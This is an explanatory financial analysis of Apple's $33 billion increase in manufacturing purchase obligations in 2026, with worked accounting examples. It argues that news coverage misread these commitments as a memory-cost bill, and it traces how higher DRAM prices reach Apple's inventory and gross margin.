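# Apple's $33 billion rise in manufacturing commitments and the cost of memory chips in 2026

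## Memory chips and how their price reaches Apple's accounts

Parts and assembly work that Apple had ordered but not yet received rose from $57.0 billion on 27 June 2026 to $89.7 billion on 26 September. This increase of about $33 billion is in commitments to buy, not in costs that Apple has already incurred. The orders cover parts of every kind, and Apple has not said how much of the total is for memory. In November, however, the technology press reported that more expensive memory chips had added $33 billion to Apple's costs. Tom's Hardware's *Apple faces unprecedented memory cost increases as RAM prices continue to surge*, published on 3 November, described a "manufacturing bill" that had "climbed by $33 billion in just a few months". MacDailyNews' *Apple boosts manufacturing purchase obligations by $33 billion to secure memory supply*, published later that month, correctly described the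 increase as purchase obligations, but its headline ties all of it to memory.

Memory became much more expensive in 2026, and the higher price affects Apple's profits after a delay. The length of that delay, and which published number changes first, depend on how Apple buys its chips and on ordinary accounting.

### The chips and where they sit

Phones, computers and servers use two main kinds of memory chip. DRAM (dynamic random-access memory), usually called RAM, is the working memory. It holds the apps and data in use as electric charges in tiny capacitors. The charges leak, so the chip rewrites them many times a second, and it loses everything when the power goes off. NAND flash is for storage. It traps charge in insulated cells that keep photos, files and apps for years without power. Flash is slower than DRAM but costs far less per gigabyte, so devices have much more of it. An iPhone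 17 Pro, for example, has 12 gigabytes of DRAM and at least 256 gigabytes of flash. News reports often call both "memory", but Apple's filings list "storage (NAND) and memory (DRAM)" separately, and the two have separate prices.

The DRAM in Apple's devices is mostly LPDDR, a low-power type designed to save battery in phones. Apple uses it in iPhones, iPads and Macs, including desktop Macs, though many other manufacturers use standard plug-in modules in their desktops. In iPhones and Macs, the LPDDR sits in the same package as the main processor or directly on top of it, while the flash chips sit separately. Owners cannot add DRAM later, so Apple needs the right chips in the right sizes before it can finish a device. It cannot ship a Mac with half the memory and let the customer buy the rest when prices fall.

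An AI server uses even more types of memory. Each AI processor has HBM (high-bandwidth memory) beside it, which is a stack of DRAM chips with thousands of vertical connections running through them, so that data reaches the processor fast enough to keep it busy. The server's general-purpose processors have their own DRAM, which in some of Nvidia's designs is LPDDR, the type that Apple buys. Flash drives hold the training data and the models.

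HBM affects Apple even though iPhones and Macs don't contain it, because the companies that make it also make conventional DRAM and have limited factory space for both. A Reuters report carried by TechCentral in January 2026 described chipmakers diverting capacity to HBM for AI servers and so restricting the supply of conventional DRAM.

### Who sells memory, and at what price

Three companies make most of the world's DRAM. Samsung Electronics and SK Hynix, both South Korean, together control two-thirds of the market, according to the Reuters report, and supply Apple. Micron, an American company, makes most of the rest. The same three dominate HBM. The investment bank Macquarie put their 2025 shares at 61% for SK Hynix, 20% for Micron and 19% for Samsung. Flash has a few more sellers, including Kioxia of Japan and SanDisk of the United States. A phone maker that dislikes one DRAM supplier's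 price has few other suppliers to turn to, and data-center customers are bidding for their chips too.

Memory chips are sold at contract prices and spot prices. A large buyer negotiates a contract price with a memory maker, which applies to an agreed type of chip for a quarter or longer. Smaller buyers, and anyone who runs short, can buy on the spot market, where traders sell chips for immediate delivery at that day's price. The spot market is much smaller than the contract market and reacts faster. In a shortage, spot prices usually jump first, and contract prices catch up as they are renegotiated. Spot prices can therefore be a decent early warning of higher contract prices, but a poor estimate of what Apple is paying.

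Published averages of contract prices come closer to what Apple pays, but they cover many buyers, and Apple's own terms are private. MacDailyNews comments that Apple is turning from short-term contracts to longer-term supply agreements. Such agreements do not necessarily fix the price. They can guarantee a quantity and let the two sides reset the price every quarter, which protects the buyer against running out of chips but much less against paying more for them.

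### Apple's quarters

Apple's financial year ends on the last Saturday of September, so its quarters differ from calendar quarters by a few days and are numbered one ahead. Apple (2026) avoids this mismatch in its results announcements by naming each quarter after the month in which it ends, so the "June quarter" is its fiscal third quarter.

| Name | Apple's fiscal quarter | Dates |
|---|---|---|
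| December quarter 2025 | First quarter of 2026 | 28 September to 27 December 2025 |
| March quarter 2026 | Second quarter of 2026 | 28 December 2025 to 28 March 2026 |
| June quarter 2026 | Third quarter of 2026 | 29 March to 27 June 2026 |
| September quarter 2026 | Fourth quarter of 2026 | 28 June to 26 September 2026 |
| December quarter 2026 | First quarter of 2027 | 27 September to 26 December 2026 |

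Each of these quarters has 13 weeks, except that every five or six years Apple adds a fourteenth week to the first quarter to stop its calendar drifting. Samsung, SK Hynix and most other companies number their quarters from January, so Samsung's third quarter covers roughly the same months as Apple's fourth.

Apple's sales have historically been highest in the December quarter, which includes the holidays. New iPhones normally go on sale in September, a week or two before the September quarter ends. A late-September count of Apple's outstanding orders therefore comes as its suppliers are preparing for the busiest three months of the year.

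### From order to cost of sales

The price of a memory chip enters Apple's records in three stages. When Apple places a firm order, the amount joins its manufacturing purchase obligations, the total it has committed to pay suppliers and contract manufacturers for parts and assembly not yet delivered. These obligations do not appear as a line on the balance sheet or reduce profit. Apple reports the total in a short passage on future cash needs in its *Form 10-Q* (2026), the quarterly report it files with the US Securities and Exchange Commission, and in the annual equivalent, the 10-K. When the supplier delivers the chip, the obligation ends and the chip becomes inventory, an asset recorded at what Apple paid, which still leaves profit unchanged. The chip's price reduces profit only when Apple sells the finished device and the price moves into cost of sales, which is what it cost to make and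 deliver the goods and services sold in the period.

Gross margin is the percentage of sales left after subtracting the cost of sales. Apple also uses the term for the dollar amount. In the June quarter Apple had sales of $109.4 billion and cost of sales of $54.6 billion. That left $54.8 billion, a gross margin of 50.1%.

A hypothetical Apple phone sells for $1,000. Its one memory chip costs $30 and everything else in it costs $470, so the gross margin is 50%. Apple sells one phone each quarter and has two $30 chips in stock at the end of the June quarter. The supplier then raises the price to $90, and Apple orders one more chip.

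| Quarter | What happens | Obligations at end of quarter | Chips in inventory at end of quarter | Chip's part of cost of sales | Gross margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June | Apple sells a phone with a $30 chip | $0 | $60 | $30 | 50% |
| September | Apple orders a chip at $90 and sells a phone with a $30 chip | $90 | $30 | $30 | 50% |
| December | The $90 chip arrives; Apple sells a phone with the last $30 chip | $0 | $90 | $30 | 50% |
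| March | Apple sells a phone with the $90 chip | $0 | $0 | $90 | 44% |

The new price enters Apple's obligations in the September quarter, its inventory in the December quarter, and its margin in the March quarter, half a year after the order. The two old chips cause part of that delay. They are carry-in inventory, parts that Apple bought earlier at lower prices and uses in products it sells later. Apple also measures inventory first-in, first-out, according to its *2025 Form 10-K* (2025), so the oldest chips go into cost of sales before the expensive ones.

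Only $60 of the $90 obligation comes from the price rise, because Apple would have owed $30 for the chip anyway. An order for three chips at the old price would also have produced a $90 obligation, so a jump in obligations could come from higher prices, more parts, or Apple ordering further ahead. The obligations are also a balance at one date. Deliveries reduce the balance and new orders add to it, so a chip ordered and received within the same quarter never appears in the quarter-end figure.

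Apple's gross margin can fall even if it raises the price of the phone enough to keep the same profit per device. If it charged $1,060 in the March quarter, it would recover the whole extra $60 and again make $500 on the phone, but $500 is only 47.2% of $1,060. To get back to 50%, it would have to charge $1,120, a rise of $120, or twice the increase in the cost of the chip.

Apple's actual delays are harder to determine. It held $7.6 billion of components in inventory on 27 June, and the products it sold in the June quarter had cost $47.2 billion, so at that pace the components would have lasted about two weeks. But Apple does not say what the components were. If a large part of them was memory, the chips bought at lower prices would have lasted much longer, since memory is only one of many costs in a device. James (2026), in *Apple CEO Tim Cook says the company is fighting 'a hundred-year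 flood'*, interpreted the inventory figures as a sign that the components were at least partly a reserve against rising prices, and called them a "buffer" against the DRAM shock. Total inventory had nearly doubled in nine months, from $5.7 billion to $11.1 billion. The delay on orders has a clearer limit, because $56.2 billion of the $57.0 billion outstanding in June was payable within 12 months.

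Apple's cost of sales rose by about $5.0 billion between the June and September quarters, far less than the $33 billion rise in its manufacturing commitments. Sean (2026), in *What Does Apple Do?*, a reading of Apple's annual report for the newsletter Second Order, calculates that products cost Apple $52.1 billion in the September quarter and services $7.6 billion. Sales rose by $5.1 billion between the two quarters. The $5.0 billion increase includes all changes in costs, not only memory.

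At the June quarter's level of sales, an extra $1 billion of memory cost would have lowered Apple's overall gross margin by about 0.9 of a percentage point and its margin on products alone by about 1.3 points. The overall margin would have fallen less because it includes services such as the App Store and iCloud, which had a gross margin of 75.6% that quarter, against 40.1% for products. Refunds of US import tariffs also affect the margin, because Apple records them as a reduction in cost of sales. In the June quarter they added about 2 points to the overall gross margin, enough to offset roughly $2 billion of extra memory cost.

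### Parts that Apple buys and resells

Apple relies on contract manufacturers, of which Foxconn is the best known, to assemble its devices. They build subassemblies and finished products in mainland China, India, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and Vietnam. Apple's manufacturing purchase obligations include what it has promised to pay these manufacturers as well as its orders for individual parts.

Apple buys some components directly from their makers and resells them to the manufacturers that assemble its devices. This lets Apple negotiate for all its manufacturers at once. Apple does not count the resale as revenue. It records what the manufacturers owe for the parts on its balance sheet as "vendor non-trade receivables", and any gain on the resale reduces its cost of sales when it sells the finished product. Suppose Apple buys a memory chip for $90 and resells it to the assembler for $95. The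 assembler's charge for the phone would include $95 for the chip, but Apple would subtract its $5 gain from the cost when the phone sells, so the chip would still cost Apple $90.

Manufacturers owed Apple $27.5 billion for such parts on 27 June, about two and a half times the value of Apple's whole inventory. By 26 September, on Sean's reading of the annual report, they owed $39.9 billion. Two manufacturers, which Apple does not name, accounted for 72% of the September amount.

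Apple does not list the parts it resells. If memory is among them, the value of some chips it has bought but not yet sold in a device will be recorded in those receivables, and its components inventory will understate how much memory it has secured. When a manufacturer buys the memory itself, Apple pays the higher price through a bigger charge for the finished device, and the chips never enter Apple's components inventory.

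## What Apple's filings show about the $33 billion

Apple filed its fiscal 2026 annual report (Form 10-K) on 3 November, a day after it announced its September-quarter results. Apple reports both its total manufacturing purchase obligations and the part payable within 12 months. The June numbers below come from Apple's *Q3 2026 Form 10-Q* (2026). Two newsletters that draw on the 10-K, Sean's and Cape Fear Advisors' *Apple, Adding It Up* (2026), give the same September numbers. The last column is calculated by subtraction.

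| Date | Total | Payable within 12 months | Payable later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 June 2026 | $57.0 billion | $56.2 billion | $0.8 billion |
| 26 September 2026 | $89.7 billion | $82.7 billion | $7.0 billion |
| Change | $32.7 billion | $26.5 billion | $6.2 billion |

### What the total includes

Apple defines its manufacturing commitments in two sentences, saying that it pays outsourcing partners to make subassemblies and "to perform final assembly and testing of finished products", and that it obtains "individual components for its products from a wide variety of individual suppliers". It then gives the total without breaking it down by part, supplier or product. The total includes screens, cameras, batteries, processors and assembly work as well as memory.

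It is unclear from the definition how much of the $89.7 billion Apple could still cancel or reschedule, which would matter if memory prices fell. Apple describes a separate category, its "other purchase obligations", as primarily "noncancelable", but does not use that word for its manufacturing obligations. Apple also does not explain in the definition how it counts parts that it resells to its assemblers. If it has ordered a $90 chip from a memory maker and the phone that will contain it from an assembler, both orders could include the same $90, so some of the increase might be double counting.

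Apple's other purchase obligations include "supplier arrangements", licensed content, distribution rights and production equipment. A payment to reserve a chipmaker's capacity might belong in this category, but the category shrank from $29.3 billion in June to $27.3 billion in September. Sean takes the fall as a sign that Apple's commitments to buy equipment declined, though a drop in any of the other items could also explain it. Even if Apple simply moved $2 billion from this category to its manufacturing commitments, the two together still grew by $30.7 billion.

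### How a commitment became a bill

John Ternus, who had succeeded Tim Cook as chief executive on 1 September, gave analysts the $33 billion figure on Apple's earnings call of 2 November, before the 10-K was published. That day's results release (Apple, 2026) mentions neither memory prices nor purchase commitments. Сизов (2026) reports in *Apple суттєво збільшив запаси комплектуючих через зростання вартості мікросхем пам'яті*, a Ukrainian article on the call, that Ternus said Apple's manufacturing purchase commitments had grown by $33 billion between the June and September quarters as it worked to improve supply. Ternus added that the number would appear in the next day's annual report. Sabih Khan, the chief operating officer, repeated the increase when he joined the call to answer questions about memory.

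Ternus had just discussed Apple's dwindling stock of cheaper memory chips, so a listener could easily assume the whole $33 billion was for memory.

Reuters reported on the call that evening. Its story, carried by CNA as *Apple forecasts margin drop in holiday quarter as rising memory costs bite* (2026), opens with Apple's warning about memory costs and its statement that it had taken steps "to lock in supplies", which still refers to commitments. On 3 November Tom's Hardware cited Reuters for Apple's expectation of higher memory costs, and said Apple had limited their effect through older and cheaper chips, savings elsewhere and price increases. The next sentence begins with "However" and introduces the $33 billion as a reported rise in the "manufacturing bill". There, the number looks like the extra cost left over after these measures. Tsai (2026), in *Apple’s Q4 2026 Results*, a blog round-up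 from the same day, quotes the Tom's Hardware article, including its link to Reuters' story on the results.

News coverage changed "commitments" to a "bill", which suggests money already owed for something received, and used a total for all parts in a story about memory. Later coverage corrected the first change more often than the second. MacDailyNews corrected only the first, on 20 November. A day later, KMUG's *애플 제조 구매 약정 897억 달러…메모리·저장장치 공급 제약 명시* (2026), from a Korean site for Apple users, noted that the commitments include many kinds of parts and that Apple had not disclosed the size of individual contracts.

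### Why it cannot be a rise in costs

Apple's product costs were $52.1 billion in the September quarter, including all parts, assembly, shipping and import duties. If $33 billion of that had been a new cost since June, everything else would have come to only $19 billion. Product costs actually rose by $4.9 billion from the June quarter, while product sales also rose.

Apple's gross margin, which was $54.8 billion in both quarters, supports the same conclusion. An extra $33 billion in costs would have reduced it by three-fifths unless Apple had raised its prices enormously, but sales rose by only $5.1 billion.

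The $33 billion is less absurd when compared with a full year's costs. Apple's products cost it about $216 billion in fiscal 2026, so $33 billion would be 15% of that. Memory prices could conceivably rise enough to add this much in a year, but the obligations are not evidence that they have, because a large part of the $89.7 billion pays for things Apple would have bought at any price.

The increase means that Apple ordered $32.7 billion more over the three months than its suppliers delivered. Adding the cost of products sold to the growth in inventories gives a rough estimate of deliveries, about $55.5 billion, which puts new orders at about $88 billion. The estimate is rough because product costs include shipping and duties that Apple probably doesn't buy through these orders, but it suggests that Apple was ordering goods at about 1.6 times the rate it was receiving them.

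Apple's manufacturing obligations in June equaled nearly 16 weeks of product costs at the June quarter's rate. By late September, they equaled more than 22 weeks at the September quarter's higher rate. Apple had either ordered further ahead or agreed to pay more for what it ordered, and very likely both.

### Season and sales growth

Some increase between June and September would be normal ahead of the holidays, but comparing one September with another removes this effect. KMUG puts the increase over 12 months at $33.5 billion, which implies a balance of about $56.2 billion in September 2025. Coincidentally, the part of the June 2026 total payable within 12 months was the same amount. The holiday season therefore cannot explain why the balance was 60% higher than a year earlier.

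The holiday build-up may still explain part of the rise since June. The balance in June 2026, before the build-up, was already slightly above that of the previous September. If Apple's orders normally grow over the summer, they were unusually high in June too, and some of the abnormal increase had happened by then. The three-month and twelve-month increases are almost the same size only because they start from almost the same balance.

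The previous year also gives an idea of how many orders a holiday quarter needs. Apple's manufacturing commitments were $56.2 billion in September 2025, and it sold $113.7 billion of products in the December quarter that followed, based on the sales in its *FY26 Q1 Consolidated Financial Statements*. For $89.7 billion to be the same proportion of holiday sales, Apple would have to sell about $180 billion of products in the December quarter of 2026.

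Product sales grew much more slowly than the obligations, rising 12.5% in the September quarter from a year earlier. If the obligations had grown at that rate, they would have increased by $7 billion to about $63 billion. Sales growth therefore leaves roughly $26 billion of the year's increase unexplained. The unexplained amount would be larger if measured against product costs, which are closer to what Apple orders. Those costs rose by 10.7%, according to Who Reports Today's *How Does Apple (AAPL) Make Money?*, a breakdown of Apple's income statement.

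### Longer contracts

The due dates give some support to MacDailyNews' suggestion that Apple has moved to longer supply agreements. Commitments payable after more than 12 months rose from $0.8 billion in June to $7.0 billion a quarter later, or from about 1% of the total to 8%. Payments due after late September 2027 are mostly for parts for devices on sale during the 2027 holidays, although suppliers' payment terms could push payment for some earlier deliveries past that date.

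These later payments still account for only 19% of the increase. The other 81% falls due within a year.

Longer ordering may explain more than 19% of the increase, because a chip payable in November 2026 and one payable in August 2027 both count as due within 12 months. If Apple had gone from ordering its memory four months ahead to eight, its memory obligations would have roughly doubled with no change in price, and none of that increase would have appeared in the column for later payments. The $6.2 billion is therefore closer to a minimum for the effect of longer contracts. Apple also does not identify what it will buy in late 2027, so some of that money may be for displays or processors.

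Ordering further ahead and paying higher prices also affect Apple's profits very differently. An order placed earlier than usual adds to Apple's obligations now and reduces them later, when Apple would otherwise have placed it, but it costs nothing extra unless the price is higher.

### New products and the Broadcom agreement

Apple had more to build in the autumn of 2026 than a year earlier. The iPhone Duo (its first folding phone) and the first Macs with touchscreens went on sale only in October. iMagazine's *Apple zarobiło 132 miliardy dolarów na czysto* (2026) notes that they therefore added nothing to September-quarter sales. But the late launch increased Apple's obligations, because parts and assembly work for the first months of Duo sales would largely have been on order but not yet delivered on 26 September. Apple also introduced new hardware for the home.

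It seems plausible that orders for the Duo account for several billion dollars of the unexplained $26 billion. In the September quarter, each dollar of product sales cost Apple about 63 cents. At that rate, $26 billion of parts and assembly would support about $42 billion of sales, half of Apple's iPhone sales in the December quarter of 2025. The Duo would have to sell extraordinarily well to need that many orders, and some of its sales would replace sales of other iPhones, reducing the parts Apple needs for those models. MacDailyNews reported on 20 November that Apple had increased Duo production after unexpectedly strong demand, but any resulting orders came too late to be included in the September figure.

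The other large candidate is Apple's multiyear supply agreement with Broadcom, an American chip company. The agreement is expected to exceed $30 billion, so it could seem to explain the $32.7 billion increase on its own.

The due dates make it unlikely that the total includes the full $30 billion. If Apple bought $30 billion of chips at an even pace over two years, $15 billion would be payable after the first 12 months. Over five years, it would be $24 billion. But in September, only $7.0 billion of the total was payable after 12 months. If the total included the full $30 billion, Apple would have to pay at least $23 billion of it in the first year, which would make little sense for a multiyear agreement.

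Apple's manufacturing commitments could include a smaller part of the Broadcom agreement. Companies often agree on a long-term relationship and an expected value, then place firm orders as they need the parts. In that case, only the firm orders would count as obligations. Under a five-year agreement with purchases at an even pace, the first year's Broadcom chips would come to $6 billion. The amount added to the obligations would be smaller still, because Apple would have been buying many of those chips anyway. The agreement is not in the other purchase obligations, at least not as a new item, since those fell during the quarter.

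### Parts already delivered

If Apple were worried about getting enough memory, it would probably take delivery early as well as place orders. Its balance sheet is consistent with early delivery.

The table shows Apple's inventories and its vendor non-trade receivables, which are the money manufacturers owe Apple for parts it has resold to them. The September balances up to 2025 come from Stock Analysis' *Apple Inc. (AAPL)*, which compiles company accounts. The December and March balances come from Apple's results statement and its *10Q Q2 2026 as filed* (2026). For September 2026, the inventories come from Сизов and the receivables from Sean.

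| Date | Inventories | Vendor non-trade receivables |
|---|---|---|
| September 2021 | $6.6 billion | $25.2 billion |
| September 2022 | $4.9 billion | $32.7 billion |
| September 2023 | $6.3 billion | $31.5 billion |
| September 2024 | $7.3 billion | $32.8 billion |
| September 2025 | $5.7 billion | $33.2 billion |
| December 2025 | $5.9 billion | $30.4 billion |
| March 2026 | $6.7 billion | $23.2 billion |
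| June 2026 | $11.1 billion | $27.5 billion |
| September 2026 | $14.5 billion | $39.9 billion |

Inventories are the more unusual of the two. From 2021 to 2025, they never exceeded $7.3 billion in September. They began to climb steeply in the June quarter of 2026, and by the end of that quarter they were 87% higher than a year earlier. By September they were two and a half times their September 2025 level.

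Almost all of the growth in inventories was in components. Cape Fear Advisors found in the 10-K that components made up $10.4 billion of the September 2026 inventories, up from $2.1 billion a year earlier. The rest, mainly finished devices, rose by only about half a billion dollars, so unsold iPhones don't explain the increase. Apple held components equal to about 4 days of product costs in September 2025 and 18 days in September 2026, based on each quarter's costs.

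Cape Fear Advisors describes Apple's response to memory prices as buying early and charging more. Apple's inventories are consistent with buying early but do not prove it, because Apple does not itemize its components, and a stock of memory chips grows in value when replacements cost more, even if the number of chips stays the same. But price alone could explain the nearly fivefold increase only if the average cost of all the parts in stock, including those unaffected by the shortage, had also risen nearly fivefold. Apple therefore almost certainly holds more parts as well as more expensive ones.

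The receivables are harder to interpret because they vary with the season. They fell by $10 billion between September 2025 and March 2026, then rose by $16.7 billion in the six months to September. Over the full year they rose 20%, from $33.2 billion to $39.9 billion. If they had grown in line with sales, by 12.5%, they would have reached about $37.3 billion. The remaining $2.6 billion could reflect more expensive memory, early purchases that Apple passed on to its assemblers, or parts for the Duo.

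Apple's stock of parts grew from $2.1 billion in September 2025 to $7.6 billion in June 2026, before the $33 billion increase in obligations began, and kept growing as the obligations rose. Deliveries reduce obligations and add to stock, so a company that was only waiting longer for its parts would tend to have larger obligations and a smaller stock. Apple's increase in both is what one would expect of a buyer trying to get parts sooner or paying more for them.

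### What Apple writes about memory

Apple discusses memory in its filings mainly in the risk factors, where companies must warn investors of what could go wrong. In the June-quarter report, it describes "a period of supply constraints and increasing costs for components" affecting advanced semiconductors, NAND and DRAM, which it attributes to industry-wide imbalances between supply and demand. Apple warns of difficulty obtaining enough components on reasonable terms, "or at all". It expects these trends to intensify, and says that raising its own prices may not make up for the higher costs and may reduce demand.

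According to Sean, Apple repeats in the 10-K that it expects memory constraints to intensify. Apple also lists memory among the higher costs that held back its product margin over the year.

Risk factors are generally weak evidence, because companies have legal reasons to list every danger they can think of. This one is stronger than most because Apple states that the constraints and rising costs are already happening, and it had to update its risk factors during the year to include them. But the first parts it lists, advanced semiconductors, presumably include the processors that other companies make for Apple. Higher prices or earlier orders for those would also increase the obligations.

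Apple does not give memory's share of the $89.7 billion, or of the increase. If Apple's orders had grown in line with sales, they would have reached $63 billion. For a higher memory price alone to explain the other $26 billion, memory would have to make up 42% of the $63 billion at the old price if the price had doubled, 21% if it had tripled, and 14% if it had quadrupled. A 42% share is hard to believe for a company that also buys screens, cameras, processors and assembly. A 14% share is much easier to believe, but it requires a very large price increase.

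Ordering further ahead has the same effect on this calculation as a higher price. If Apple paid twice as much for each chip and ordered twice as many months' supply, its memory obligations would quadruple, just as they would if only the price had quadrupled. Two-thirds of the increase would come from the higher price of the chips on order, and one-third from ordering some chips earlier than Apple otherwise would have, counted at the old price.

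## What Apple's executives said and what happened to its margins

Apple's gross margin is better evidence than its orders of what higher memory prices have already cost the company. Tim Cook discussed memory on Apple's quarterly earnings calls with analysts in January, April and July 2026, and John Ternus did so in November. Kevan Parekh, the chief financial officer, gave the margins and forecasts. The executives' descriptions of the problem became steadily more alarming. The effect on the margin appeared more slowly, partly because refunds of import tariffs raised the margin in the June and September quarters.

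### From "minimal impact" to "unprecedented"

On 29 January Cook said that memory had a "minimal impact" on the December quarter's gross margin, which was 48.2%, and that he expected a slightly larger effect in the March quarter. Stock Analysis' *Apple Earnings Call Transcripts* still mentions memory costs in its short summary of the call. Apple forecast a margin of 48% to 49% for the March quarter, according to MacRumors' *Apple Reports Record-Setting 1Q 2026 Results* (2026). The actual margin was 49.3%.

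Cook gave the first clear warning on the April call, when he said that Apple had paid more for memory in the March quarter than in the December quarter and that he expected it to pay "significantly more" in the June quarter. He repeated both points on the July call, which *One last time, this is Tim* (Snell, 2026) transcribes in full. Parekh said on the same call that the June margin, without tariff refunds, had landed at the midpoint of April's forecast. That margin was 48.1%, or 50.1% with the refunds. Apple's forecasts normally span one percentage point, so the April range was probably 47.5% to 48.5%.

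On Apple's July earnings call, Cook confirmed that the company had paid significantly more for memory and said it expected to pay even more in the September quarter. When a Morgan Stanley analyst later asked about Apple's recent price increases, Cook said the company had raised prices "reluctantly" because it was in "a hundred-year flood on the memory pricing". Oreskovic (2026), in *Tim Cook signed off on his final Apple earnings call*, presented the flood remark as a parting warning.

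An analyst from J.P. Morgan asked Parekh whether exchange rates or component costs explained the falling margin. Parekh replied that exchange rates had little effect. Without refunds, the margin had fallen by 1.2 points between the March and June quarters, and he attributed "more than 100%" of this to memory. That is possible if savings elsewhere offset part of the increase in memory costs. For example, if memory had reduced the margin by 2 points and savings had raised it by 0.8, the net fall would be 1.2 points, and memory would account for 167% of it. Parekh forecast a margin of 47% to 48% for the September quarter, including about one point from refunds, and said that memory again explained more than the whole of the expected decline.

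In July, Cook said that Apple was short of Macs, and to a lesser extent of iPhones and iPads, mainly because it could not get enough of the advanced processors inside them. He blamed Apple's own forecasts, which had underestimated demand. Memory was a smaller supply problem then, and the main difficulty was its price. In his notes on the November call, *He admit it!*, Snell (2026) reports that the processor shortage was easing while memory remained a problem.

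Apple's September-quarter margin was 47.9%, close to the top of the forecast range. On 2 November Ternus told analysts, "What we're seeing with memory pricing right now is unprecedented." TechRadar called this Apple's "bleakest warning" yet on the subject. *Apple Flags Holiday Margin Drop as Memory Pricing Turns Unprecedented* (Blake, 2026) reports that Ternus also said memory had cost Apple more in the September quarter than in the June quarter and would cost more again in the December quarter. Parekh said that, excluding refunds from both quarters, the margin had fallen by about a percentage point since the June quarter, "primarily driven by higher memory costs".

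Parekh forecast a margin of 45% to 46% for the December quarter. Snell writes that the expected drop is "all due to memory prices", but Parekh also named the cost of Siri AI, Apple's new version of its assistant. Its cloud computing will add to the cost of services. Apple will also record part of the revenue from each device later, over the years the owner uses Siri AI.

The executives' forecasts changed more meaningfully than their adjectives. In July, Cook said Apple saw "market pricing" for memory continuing to increase, which "could" have a growing effect on its business. In November, Ternus expected "the pricing for memory purchases" to keep increasing, which Blake takes to mean the prices Apple itself pays.

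### Margins without the tariff refunds

The refunds are for import duties Apple paid in earlier quarters, so they raise the margin without making the current quarter's devices cheaper to build.

The table gives Apple's gross margins with and without this help. The September and December 2025 margins come from Apple's accounts. In July, Parekh gave the June 2026 margins and the changes used here to calculate the March product and services margins. *Apple Reports Q4 2026 Revenue of $114.5 Billion* (Voorhees, 2026) gives the September 2026 margins for products and services.

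| Quarter | Total, reported | Total, without refunds | Products, reported | Products, without refunds | Services |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | 47.2% | 47.2% | 36.2% | 36.2% | 75.3% |
| December 2025 | 48.2% | 48.2% | 40.7% | 40.7% | 76.5% |
| March 2026 | 49.3% | 49.3% | 38.7% | 38.7% | 76.7% |
| June 2026 | 50.1% | 48.1% | 40.1% | about 37.4% | 75.6% |
| September 2026 | 47.9% | about 46.9% | 37.2% | about 35.8% | 76.0% |

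The product margins without refunds are calculations that assume all the refunds reduced the cost of products, not services. Parekh's figures support that assumption for the June quarter. He said refunds had added about 2 points to the total margin and over 2.5 points to the product margin. Two points of that quarter's total sales is $2.2 billion, or 2.8% of product sales, which is consistent with his product figure.

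Excluding refunds, Apple's total margin fell by about 1.2 points in each of the June and September quarters. The reported margins include the refunds, which makes June look excellent and September look like a sudden slump. Smaller refunds, rather than higher production costs, accounted for nearly half of the reported drop in September.

Refunds also affect comparisons with the previous year. Nusca (2026), in *Soaring memory costs haven't softened Apple's margins...yet*, notes that the September-quarter margin rose from 47.2% to 47.9% over 12 months. Without the refunds, it would have fallen slightly, to about 46.9%. The earlier quarter is also an imperfect baseline, because Apple was then paying the kind of import duties it has since recovered.

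Subtracting a full point for the refunds from September's margin gives a decline of 1.2 points since June, slightly more than the "about a point" Parekh described. Rounding probably explains the difference. Apple reports that the refunds added $0.05 to its September-quarter earnings per share. Its profit and earnings per share imply about 14.6 billion shares, so the refunds added about $730 million after tax. At the 16.5% tax rate Parekh had forecast, this is about $0.9 billion before tax, or 0.8 of a point of margin. The decline without refunds was therefore between 1.0 and 1.2 points.

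This complication should soon disappear. Apple has received the "vast majority" of its refunds, according to MacDailyNews's (2026) live notes on the November call, and Snell says there will be none in the December quarter.

### What a point of margin is worth

Excluding refunds, Apple's gross margin was about one percentage point lower in the September quarter than in the June quarter. On September-quarter sales of $114.5 billion, that reduced gross profit by roughly $1.1 billion. Apple attributes most of the decline to memory costs.

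The $1.1 billion is a shortfall against what gross profit would have been at that higher margin. Without refunds, gross profit still rose from about $52.6 billion to $53.7 billion, because sales growth outweighed the thinner margin.

The shortfall is larger when measured from the March quarter, because the margin without refunds fell by about 2.4 points in six months, equivalent to $2.7 billion at the September quarter's sales. Parekh said memory more than accounted for the first 1.2 points and "primarily" accounted for the rest. Even if "primarily" means just over half, memory cost Apple about $2 billion more in the September quarter than it would have at March's share of sales. The true amount is probably higher, since savings elsewhere hid some of the increase. March was also not a normal baseline, because Apple was already paying more for memory than it had in December.

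The $33 billion increase in manufacturing commitments is about 30 times the dollar value of the one-point margin shortfall. The commitments include the full price of parts that Apple has yet to receive, whereas the margin fell only because the cost of the goods it had already sold rose faster than sales. The margin also reflects any savings on other parts, which would offset some of the higher cost of memory.

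Snell calls the $33 billion "a lot of bill inflation" and blames the memory crisis. Even spread over a full year's sales ($479 billion in fiscal 2026), an extra $33 billion in costs would have lowered Apple's margin from the March quarter's 49.3% to about 42%, well below any margin it reported or forecast in 2026.

### How older chips delay the cost

Cook and Ternus both said Apple's cheaper carry-in inventory was softening the effect of higher memory prices. Cook expected the benefit to shrink after the September quarter. In November, Ternus still expected some benefit in the December quarter but said it would fade "over time".

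Suppose a company sells 10 million devices a quarter, each with one memory chip. It always keeps 5 million chips in stock and uses the oldest first. The price of a chip starts at $20, rises to $40 in the first quarter and $60 in the second, and stays there.

| Quarter | Price of new chips | Average cost of chips in devices sold | Saving from older chips | Value of stock at end of quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
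| Before the rise | $20 | $20 | $0 | $100 million |
| First | $40 | $30 | $100 million | $200 million |
| Second | $60 | $50 | $100 million | $300 million |
| Third | $60 | $60 | $0 | $300 million |

In the first quarter, half the devices contain $20 chips from the old stock and half contain new $40 chips, for an average of $30. The company saves $100 million compared with buying all its chips at the new price. It saves the same amount in the second quarter, when its old chips cost $40 and the price of new ones has risen to $60.

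The saving disappears in the third quarter because the 5 million chips the company still has in stock cost $60 each, the same as new ones. The cost of memory in each device rises by another $10 that quarter, even though the market price doesn't change. A company in this position could truthfully tell investors that memory would hurt its margin more next quarter, even if it expected prices to level off.

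A larger stock would delay the increase longer. With 15 million chips in stock at the start, bought at $20 each, the average cost per chip in the first four quarters would be $20, $30, $50 and $60. The company would still reach the full price, but one quarter later.

The stock in the example triples in value while the saving from it disappears, so the growth in Apple's components inventory does not contradict its executives' warnings of a shrinking benefit. In a passage that Tsai quotes, Tom's Hardware wrote in November that Apple's cushion was "getting thinner". That is plausible if the cushion is Apple's price advantage, even though the inventory is growing.

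Because of the delay, the September quarter's margin partly reflects memory prices from before the quarter. Even if prices had stopped rising on 26 September, Apple's costs would probably have kept rising for a while.

### Cheaper parts, higher prices and services

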